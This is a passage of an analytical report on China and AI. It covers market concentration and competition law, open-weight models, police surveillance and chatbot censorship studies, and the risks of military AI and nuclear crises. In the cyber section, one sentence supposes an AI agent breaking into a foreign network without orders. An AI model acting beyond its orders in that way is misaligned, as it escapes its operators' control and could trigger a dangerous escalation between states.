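| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | About 3,400 | About 1,800 | About 1,200 or more |

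Model services are therefore more concentrated than the market in the four-firm example. ByteDance sells the most model usage, while Alibaba is strongest in renting out computing power. Huawei sells both chips and cloud services. Tencent has a small cloud business, but almost everyone in China uses its app WeChat, so Tencent can reach them without paying another company for access.

The figure for model services leaves out models that customers run on their own computers. Many government agencies, banks and energy companies prefer to do this for security reasons. IDC finds this market less concentrated, because these customers tend to buy from suppliers that specialise in their region or industry. On the other hand, the index for public cloud treats China Telecom and China Mobile as rivals, although both are state-owned.

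Cloud computing seems less concentrated in China than in the United States. Jernite and colleagues calculate that the top three companies have 52 per cent of the Chinese market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google collect almost 82 per cent of American providers' cloud revenue. The comparison is rough because the American figure covers worldwide sales, while the Chinese figure covers only sales in China.

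### Developers without a cloud business

Low prices are hardest on developers that have no other business to pay for training. In September 2026, investors valued Z.ai at $45 billion, more than 400 times its 2025 revenue, even though its value had fallen by over half from a peak in July. If the company's growth disappoints investors, only much higher prices could justify that valuation.

Z.ai came fourth by revenue in IDC's ranking for 2025 but was not in the top five by tokens, which suggests that it charges more per token than some larger rivals. MiniMax was in neither top five. However, the ranking covers only the Chinese market, and MiniMax also has foreign customers, such as Polsia.

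These developers often depend on companies that compete with them. Z.ai frequently sells abroad through partnerships with Alibaba Cloud, and Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in Moonshot by 2024. If a large group took over a struggling developer, the market would become more concentrated without anyone breaking the law.

### What competition law has done

China cracked down on its largest technology companies in the early 2020s and has since revised two competition laws. Since 2022 the Anti-Monopoly Law has explicitly forbidden dominant companies from abusing their position through data, algorithms, technology, capital or platform rules. The revised law also covers mergers too small for the usual review, which matters for AI because a promising developer may have very little revenue when a larger company buys it.

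The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, covers conduct such as faking traffic or locking customers in by technical means. According to Jernite and colleagues, it also prohibits companies from training products on data scraped from platforms. This protects platforms from copying, but it could also protect their market position, because a platform's owner can still train on the data while a newcomer cannot. Korinek and Vipra make a similar point about privacy laws that stop companies from sharing data.

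In 2024 the Supreme People's Court added that companies that use algorithms to coordinate their behaviour may be forming an illegal monopoly agreement. Few mature cases have involved AI so far. In an older dispute, the software company Qihoo 360 sued Tencent for blocking competing applications and lost, because the court found that users could easily switch to alternatives. Courts have also rejected several claims from customers who said that platforms used their data to charge them more.

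Regulators have been stricter than judges and ordered Alibaba to open up its data, payment system and apps. The authorities could therefore act against a dominant AI company, but it is hard to predict whether they would, because none of these cases involved the price of AI models.

### How open models keep prices down

If a cloud company charges far more for an open-weight model than it costs to run, a competitor can download the same model and undercut it. SiliconFlow, which hosts other developers' open models, came fourth by tokens in China in 2025, ahead of much larger companies. A newcomer like this doesn't have to pay for training, but it does need chips, and a large cloud company can usually run the same model more cheaply. Open release may therefore let more companies offer good models while most customers still use a few big clouds.

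The same competition makes it hard for the developer to recover the cost of training. Many Chinese developers hope to earn money by installing their models and adapting them for particular industries. Others have a different main business. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, and that it had entered the market too late to attract attention in any other way. A company that catches up has less reason to give its models away. As of 23 September 2026, Meta's latest open model with at least 100 billion parameters was still Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025.

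In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves. If they all did so, the models customers had already downloaded would soon be out of date. Whatever safety risks open models pose, losing them would remove an important check on prices.

This year's releases mostly contradict Anthropic's view. Jernite and colleagues found 12 Chinese organisations and two American ones with open models of at least 500 billion parameters. The Chinese models include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, which had kept some earlier models closed.

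But ByteDance, the biggest seller of model services in China, is missing from the list even at 100 billion parameters. The list also leaves out closed Chinese models, so it can't be used to check whether some companies are holding back better ones. Anthropic's claim fits ByteDance, but not Chinese developers in general.

### One supplier or two for the rest of the world

Jernite and colleagues count 22 organisations worldwide with models of at least 500 billion parameters, including four American companies whose closed models they assume are that large. Eighteen of the 22 are Chinese or American, two are South Korean, one is French and one is Russian. In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 63 per cent of the world market in the second quarter of 2025, while the six Chinese companies large enough to be listed had about 11 per cent between them.

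More Chinese competition would reduce concentration worldwide, but not necessarily within each country. Suppose American suppliers acted as one company and held the entire market, giving an index of 10,000. If Chinese suppliers, also acting as one, took half of it, the index would fall to 50² + 50² = 5,000. But if half the countries bought only American AI and the other half only Chinese AI, each country would still have a single supplier and an index of 10,000.

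Some Chinese thinkers want to win these countries quickly. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI through countries outside the two powers, "even at a loss if necessary". Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to officials, but he does not speak for the government. He also argues that China's open models prevent American companies from gaining a monopoly. Cheap Chinese AI may hold American prices down for years and still leave some countries dependent on China.

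The harder it is to switch away from Chinese AI suppliers, the more dependent countries will become on them. A hospital that runs an open Qwen model on its own servers can keep using it if relations with China break down, or replace it with another model. Replacing a whole network is much harder. Huawei has built telecoms and data infrastructure in several African countries, and in 2024 it agreed with the mobile operator MTN and China Telecom to expand 5G, cloud and AI services there. Chinese state banks finance many such projects.

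The American government is encouraging its companies to export similar packages of chips, data infrastructure, models and applications. A country that buys either package would have to replace several parts at once to switch suppliers. Governments can make switching easier by buying the model separately from the machines and requiring machines that can run other models, but they would still depend on the few companies that make the chips.

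### How to recognise an oligopoly

A company can gain a large market share by charging low prices, so a large share does not prove that customers are suffering. In an oligopoly, a few companies can keep prices well above their costs because customers have no better alternative. ByteDance does not yet fit this description. Its share of revenue in 2025 was a few points below its share of tokens, so it charged less per token than the average provider.

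However, a company trying to drive out its rivals would also charge low prices. Stronger evidence would come after some competitors had left. If the remaining companies then raised prices while their costs fell, and no newcomer undercut them, that would point to an oligopoly. A price rise during a chip shortage would not, because shortages raise prices even in competitive markets. Some Chinese providers have already raised prices during such shortages, while ByteDance has said it will not.

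Another bad sign would be customers staying with the leader when a rival offered a better model at a lower price. A company may have built AI agents that rely on one cloud's databases, access controls and records of past work. It would have to rebuild much of this to move elsewhere, even if changing the model itself took only a few lines of code. Regulators could measure the problem by tracking how many customers switch after a rival releases a better model. They could also check whether cloud owners offer other developers' models on the same terms as their own.

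Chinese business customers may not resist higher prices much at first. In IDC's survey, cost ranked fifth among the factors that affect their use of large models, behind performance, security and legal compliance, answer quality, and availability on their AI platform.

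## How AI could strengthen authoritarian rule

To stay in power, authoritarian governments need many people to watch the opposition, report what it says and break up its protests, and any of these people can refuse. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees, and even more informers, in a country of 16 million. Yet when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

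If AI did more of the work of repression, a ruler would need fewer people and have less to fear from those who changed sides. This is one way rulers could become nearly impossible to remove, the outcome Dafoe feared. The table divides this work into five tasks and separates what researchers and reporters have documented in China from what is still conjecture for each one.

| Task | Documented in China | Conjecture |
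|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Police buy cameras, and a system in Xinjiang combines records about residents | One system that combines all records about everyone in the country |
| Identifying people | Police buy facial recognition, sometimes for tens of millions of faces | Reliable identification of everyone in a large crowd |
| Predicting behaviour | Software in Xinjiang flags people as possible threats | Accurate forecasts of who will protest |
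| Censorship | Chatbots refuse political questions, and companies filter content automatically | AI that checks every private conversation |
| Enforcement | Police hire fewer officers after buying AI | Machines that make arrests or fire on crowds without human help |

### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology reduces unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news articles. These included street protests, demands for aid and threats of a boycott. They then searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in the north-eastern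 province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before then, which suggests the police were reacting to the unrest. But something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases.

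To deal with this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives the police no obvious separate reason to buy software. They predicted unrest from local weather, letting the weather have a stronger effect on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Using only this predicted unrest, they found a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather could also affect purchases by damaging the local economy, but the result changed little when they controlled for local income and government revenue.

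After unrest, the police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This supports the idea that software can replace some of the people a ruler depends on, though the evidence shows only slower hiring, not a smaller police force.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather made unrest more likely, and compared areas where the police had bought a lot of AI with areas where they had bought little. Their main estimate is:

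effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI

In areas where the police had already bought an average amount of AI, a one-unit increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 units. Where they had bought one standard deviation more than average, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69 units, a quarter less. Where the police had bought more cameras as well as more AI, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

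AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. But the result is not very precise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it falls short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The study also relies on news reports. If areas with more police AI were better at keeping unrest out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it is. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effects were similar for protests and for milder events, which censors have less reason to hide.

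Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think one reason is that police contracts give companies money and large amounts of data, both of which can help them develop other products. Contracts with other government bodies in the same areas generally led to smaller gains.

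Repression and innovation can therefore reinforce each other. Unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts help companies improve their software, and the police can then buy better software. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. They also describe most of the new products as small advances.

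### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has gone furthest in Xinjiang, the western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that officials there used. The app connects to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about people and flags some of them as possible threats. According to Human Rights Watch, officials detained some of the people it flagged and sent them to political education camps. The wider campaign affected 13 million Turkic Muslims.

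The Associated Press later reached similar conclusions from different evidence: leaked emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. According to The Independent's version of the story, reporters checked phone numbers in the leak and compared its contents with public records. They found that Landasoft's software had targeted, tracked and graded almost the entire Uyghur population of the region.

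Some of the technology was American. Landasoft had been an agent for IBM's i2 software and, according to an AP report carried by MarketBeat, copied i2 to build a policing platform. That platform tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. IBM said it had no record of any sale of i2 to the Public Security Bureau. The AP investigation, also carried by Fortune (2025), found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies over 25 years.

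Because the two investigations started from different sources, a police app and a supplier's files, they are strong evidence that the authorities used software to sort a whole population. They do not show that software replaced the enforcers, since officials still had to use the app, question people and run the camps. The software may have made officials less likely to refuse, because those working from a computer's list do not have to decide for themselves that a neighbour is dangerous. This is plausible, but neither investigation tested it.

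### What Chinese chatbots will not discuss

The police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied end in 2019, before today's language models existed. A language model could help the police read messages and summarise reports, but there is better evidence on how these models limit what citizens can learn. Chinese rules from 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and developers must register a public service before launching it. By November 2025, developers had registered 611 generative AI services, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

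*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. The study appeared in 2026, but three of its four Chinese models date from 2023. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent.

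Some answers were worse than a refusal, which at least shows the user that something is missing. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer, to a question about internet censorship, left out the national firewall and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully.

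Pan and Xu's study can't prove that government rules caused these differences, because Chinese models might have learned from already censored text. But if that were the cause, the language of the question should matter a great deal, and it mattered much less than where the developer was based. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models, and the version tested predated the rules.

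*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi supplied a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same request when it was set in China and pointed the user to official channels.

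The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising other people, refusing 60 per cent of these and 33 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors had the same priority. They left a lot of criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together.

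These results come from a preprint and are mostly for requests in English. In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about other countries was much smaller, partly because the models often avoided the question without openly refusing. They did this in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, but they refused only 23 per cent of those requests.

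Most users will seldom notice the censorship in Chinese AI models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a broad range of social topics from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent of prompts in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, less than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at 3.9 per cent. It refused most often on sensitive Chinese topics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about foreign ones, but that some apparent refusals were not censorship, because the model did not recognise the person.

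Companies are also automating censorship. People can get around a filter that looks for banned words by using a nickname or a pun, but a filter based on a language model can recognise the meaning even if the words are new. Pan and Xu quote the Cyberspace Administration's account of a campaign between April and July 2025, in which companies such as 360 improved this kind of filter to block political and pornographic content more accurately. The regulator was describing its own success, so we don't know how much more accurate the filters became or how many human censors they replaced.

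A chatbot's refusal is also harder for outsiders to detect than a deleted post, because researchers can find and count posts that disappear, but only the user sees a refusal. Since people use chatbots to draft, translate and plan, censorship can affect work they never meant to publish.

### Why it might not work so well

One objection is that the data are too poor. Chinese local governments buy their own systems, so one city's records may not be compatible with its neighbour's. Predictions of rare behaviour also produce mostly false alarms, as in cancer screening. If 1,300 of the 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang were planning violence, and software flagged 200,000 people including all 1,300, more than 99 per cent of those flagged would be innocent.

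A government that wants to frighten people might accept that error rate, even though a hospital could not, because detaining innocent people also warns everyone else. Scattered records may not be much of an obstacle, since facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest even though separate local police forces bought it. A determined government can also combine its records. In Xinjiang, the regional government bought almost 40 per cent of the police AI, and central buying makes it easier to connect systems.

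Bad information inside the government is harder to fix. Officials who fear punishment tell their superiors what they want to hear, and an AI system trained on their reports will repeat the same mistakes. Cameras can show where people go but not what they think of the government, and people who know they are under surveillance have more reason to hide their opinions. Rulers have therefore often tolerated some criticism, which helps them find corrupt officials and failed policies. Chinese chatbots seem to block some of this criticism. Liu and colleagues found that the chatbots refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without trying to organise anyone. Three of the four models could distinguish criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests, so developers had probably made the filter broader than necessary, perhaps for fear of the regulator.

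A company can keep a record of the questions its chatbot refuses, and officials could learn from those questions without the public seeing any answers. AI could also analyse camera footage or complaints and send the results straight to Beijing, giving local officials fewer chances to hide bad news. But the chatbot records would be useful only until people learned to keep their complaints away from chatbots. A ruler might then get excellent warning of small protests and still not notice that most of the country had turned against him.

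Chinese privacy law protects people less from the state than from businesses. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 limits how organisations use personal data, and rules from June 2025 stop businesses from insisting on a face scan if customers can prove their identity another way. These laws can help someone who objects to a face scanner at the entrance to their apartment block. However, they permit cameras in public places for public security, and state bodies do not need a person's consent to use data for their legal duties. The police can easily claim that watching a protester serves public security, and anyone who disagrees would have to convince a court that, like the police, answers to the Communist Party.

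Finally, citizens can use AI themselves to explain a law, translate foreign news or draft a complaint. An open-weight model gives them more freedom, because they can run it at home, where no company sees their questions, and retrain it to refuse less. But a protest needs large numbers of people, and few will go to that trouble. China began to block ChatGPT in February 2023, so most people use filtered Chinese services. Determined people have long been able to get around Chinese internet censorship, but the extra effort deters most others.

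### Exports and influence abroad

Chinese companies sell surveillance systems to other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China had 158 deals for projects that companies described as "smart cities", and Germany had 124.

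Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had unrest. They did not buy more of other advanced technologies from China in those years, and mature democracies were not more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This does not prove that Chinese technology caused the decline, because a government that plans to weaken the courts or parliament may buy surveillance AI as part of the same plan.

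Democracies buy these systems too, and buy more of them. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country. We calculated the last row from the rows above.

| Supplier | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| China's share | 9% | 26% |

As a supplier, China matters most to the governments most likely to misuse the technology, but about three quarters of these governments' deals were with suppliers from other countries. If China stopped exporting, many of these governments could buy elsewhere. The figures are rough because they count small and large contracts equally and come mostly from company announcements. American companies may not announce sales to autocracies, but Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the United States.

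The filters on Chinese chatbots may also reach users abroad. A filter in a company's online service disappears when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere, but a filter trained into the model stays in every copy until someone retrains it. Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of the filtering came from each. Their results suggest that the filters mainly protect China's own government, since the models usually helped with political activity in other countries. A foreign autocrat who wanted the same protection would have to add his own filter, which an open-weight model would allow.

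AI could also make influence operations cheaper. A government that secretly tries to sway opinion abroad needs people who can write convincingly in foreign languages and run many false accounts, and a language model can do much of that writing. More posts may not change more minds, however, since people may ignore them.

Chinese propaganda can also reach foreigners without a secret operation. Liu and colleagues cite research that found text from state-controlled media in AI training data, and found that such text makes a model's answers more favourable to the leaders it praises. This may help explain why two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers that were friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, a result reported in Osmonbekov's Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026). Chinese speakers in Singapore or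 Canada could therefore get a version of events closer to Beijing's even if they avoid Chinese companies.

Democracies often buy surveillance AI for ordinary police work. Under a 2020 deal, Brazil's federal police used Israeli technology to seize drug smugglers' assets. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in the electoral institutions of mature democracies that bought Chinese systems. In these countries, courts, journalists and opposition parties can expose abuses and sometimes stop them. But surveillance systems last for years, and a later government could use them to weaken those checks.

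## How AI rivalry could lead to crisis or war

Karl Mueller explains that AI could cause a war only if it gave leaders a new or stronger motive to attack and the risks failed to deter them. His essay appears in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

AI rivalry could lead to war if, in a crisis, leaders have less time to decide, lose confidence in their nuclear weapons, or mistake a cyber operation for the start of an attack. They may also fear that a rival will soon become permanently stronger.

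### Less time to decide

Armed forces use AI to search images, radar data and intercepted messages for targets, and to suggest what to do about them. If one side can find and strike a target within minutes, the other has to react faster. Its officers may then approve a system's suggestions without checking them, or let the system act by itself. If the system mistakes a military exercise for an attack, the response could start a war.

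Human doubt mattered in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI might do worse because it could miss something that people grasp intuitively, repeat biases in its training data, or be misled by an opponent. John Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, warns that software that merges many sources into one picture "may create false confidence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026).

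The main objection is that a false alarm does not force anyone to go to war. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can also wait and check the alarm. But a weaker country that is not sure its weapons would survive may not want to wait. The Soviet Union built a system, called the "dead hand", to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might tempt other states that are falling behind.

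### What the two armed forces use

Procurement records are one of the best public sources on Chinese military AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with military ties were the leading suppliers, but many newer private firms and civilian universities also won contracts. With so many suppliers, foreign governments can't slow the Chinese military much by blacklisting a few.

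Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, has shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it says can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same.

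These are the developers' own claims, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products exist. A tender shows what a military unit wants, which may be very different from the systems it has working. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek helped, because anyone can download its models.

The United States has comparable systems. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, grew into software that helps units choose targets. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), also from CSET, reports that the software let about 20 people in one army corps do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Both countries are therefore trying to speed up the work that precedes a strike, but this doesn't show that either would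 let AI launch a nuclear weapon.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed that last possibility when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement on nuclear weapons before. The two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the readout.

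The nuclear promise covers only the decision to use the weapons. It does not restrict AI that detects missiles, recommends targets or carries orders, though any of these systems could mislead the person who decides. It also doesn't define human control, so a leader with three minutes to accept or reject a machine's warning would still count as being in control. Neither country gets a way to check on the other. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes the promise as "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were unlikely to hand that decision to a machine anyway.

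Both governments have since repeated the principle in their own words, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In November 2025, China wrote that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep control of all relevant weapons systems. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing the president's decisions on nuclear use and for carrying them out. This promise covers more steps than the 2024 statement, but it binds only the United States.

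A person "in the loop" must normally select and approve a target before a weapon can attack it. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it does not need their approval to attack. The phrase "human control" in the 2024 statement could cover either arrangement. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. The incident channel that Beijing and Washington agreed to set up in September could give them a way to report a malfunction, but it does not settle what AI may do in a nuclear force.

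### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country can deter a nuclear attack if some of its own weapons would survive and reach the attacker's cities. AI might undermine this second-strike capability by combining sensor data well enough to find submarines and mobile launchers. It might also improve missile defences enough to stop the few missiles that survived, or help hackers cut the communications that carry launch orders. A government that feared losing its weapons might put them on high alert or fire them early in a crisis. China has more reason to worry than the United States because it has far fewer nuclear weapons.

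James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that even superintelligence could eliminate a well-prepared nuclear force. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that an attack would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that the attacker could never test the whole plan.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard this is. Suppose a country has 200 separate launchers, and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attack has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives, and one could be enough to destroy a city.

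The attacker's task would be easier if all the launchers shared a flaw, such as a communications network that hackers could shut down. Fearon replies that countries can keep nuclear systems off outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. Any loss of communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

The defender has many other options, most of which do not require advanced AI. It can build decoys, choose routes at random or use missiles that change course in flight. Russia's concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could put some in Lake Qinghai, a suggestion that Fearon credits to a colleague, Andrew Lim. A desperate country might even smuggle small bombs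 into its rival's territory in advance.

Some of these countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. Smuggled bombs could fall into the wrong hands, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch cannot be called back. The countermeasures also take time to build, and leaders might panic before that work is finished. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

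Rendall and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon accepts that he can't rule out every imaginable power, but replies that if AI could do anything, there would be no sensible way to prepare, and it would be unwise to trust even one's own government with it. His argument is a convincing reason not to expect a planned surprise attack, but it is less reassuring about a crisis in which both sides are already afraid.

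### Fear of a permanent shift in power

A government might start a war because it expects to be weaker later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains the logic. A rising state can promise to treat its rival generously, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

A simplified version has two periods and a contested prize worth 1 in each. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. A war in either period reduces its payoff by c, and the winner keeps the prize from then on.

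If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2p1 − c, because victory brings the prize in both periods. If it waits, its rival can concede at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Later the rival needs to offer only what the declining state could expect from fighting then, p2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 − c. Because c appears in both expressions, it cancels out, and the declining state prefers war now when 2p1 − p2 is greater than 1.

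| Chance of winning now (p1) | Chance of winning later (p2) | Value of war now | Value of waiting | 2p1 − p2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 − c | 1.5 − c | 1.1 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 − c | 1.5 − c | 0.7 | Wait |

In this model, the danger comes from a state that is clearly stronger now but expects to decline steeply. That could be the United States if China were about to overtake it in AI, or China in a fight near its own coast if it expected American AI to wipe out its advantage there. A state with only an even chance of winning today never prefers war in the model, however bad its future looks.

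The model leaves out much, including allies and domestic politics. It assumes that both sides know the probabilities, although nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. It also assumes that victory ends the rivalry for good, but an attack on data centres might only delay the rival's AI programme.

The model's most important omission is the scale of nuclear war. The cost of war cancels out of the choice between fighting now and fighting later only if it is no greater than p2, the declining state's chance of winning later. Above that, the state would rather give up the prize later than fight for it, so waiting is worth 1 however high the cost rises. With chances of winning of 0.8 now and 0.5 later, the state prefers to wait once the cost exceeds 0.6, or 60 per cent of the prize's value in one period, and the cost of a nuclear war would be far higher than that.

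Fearon now gives a related reason to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a rival with a larger economy and a better army. If so, even enormous growth from AI might not let one nuclear power conquer another.

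A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that the world will become much more dangerous, whoever wins, if AI undermines deterrence.

Still, governments have taken terrible risks to avoid decline. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race. But they might also be content to let American companies develop advanced AI first. They could then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. In that case, an attack would interrupt research that China hoped to benefit from.

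### Taiwan and its chip factories

Several of these pressures could combine over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island, and Xi called it one of four "red lines" at the Lima meeting, according to Dawn. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including NVIDIA's. A war or blockade could cut American AI developers off from new chips almost immediately.

China would suffer as well, but it would lose less if export controls already stopped it from buying the best chips. The controls may therefore weaken one of its reasons not to attack Taiwan. However, capturing the factories would not give China a working supply of chips, because the factories depend on foreign machines, materials and software. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the island's chip industry, so chips are at most one consideration among several.

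*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that the United States make more AI chips at home. That would protect American developers from a blockade of Taiwan. It could also lead Beijing to think that Washington had less to lose there and might not defend the island.

AI could also affect how a war is fought. Fearon warns that better targeting might help China disable American forces in the region early in an attack. American bases there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He recommends relying more on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, which are harder to find. On balance, he guesses that AI would favour defenders, because attackers have to move and so expose themselves. An invasion fleet, for example, would have to cross about 130 kilometres of open water. Mueller adds that if war broke out, either side might attack the other's AI industry,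 even if the war's cause had nothing to do with AI.

### Cyber operations that look like an attack

In Lima, Biden also raised concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on critical civilian infrastructure, according to the White House. Governments often break into foreign networks to steal information, but the same access can let them shut those networks down. A defender who finds an intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing for war.

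During a crisis, a government that found foreign code in its power grid or military communications might decide that an attack had begun and strike before it lost more systems. AI could make such discoveries more common by letting one side attempt many more intrusions at once. An AI agent that broke into a foreign network without orders could cause the same alarm.

An undetected intrusion can also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, and neither would see a reason to back down.

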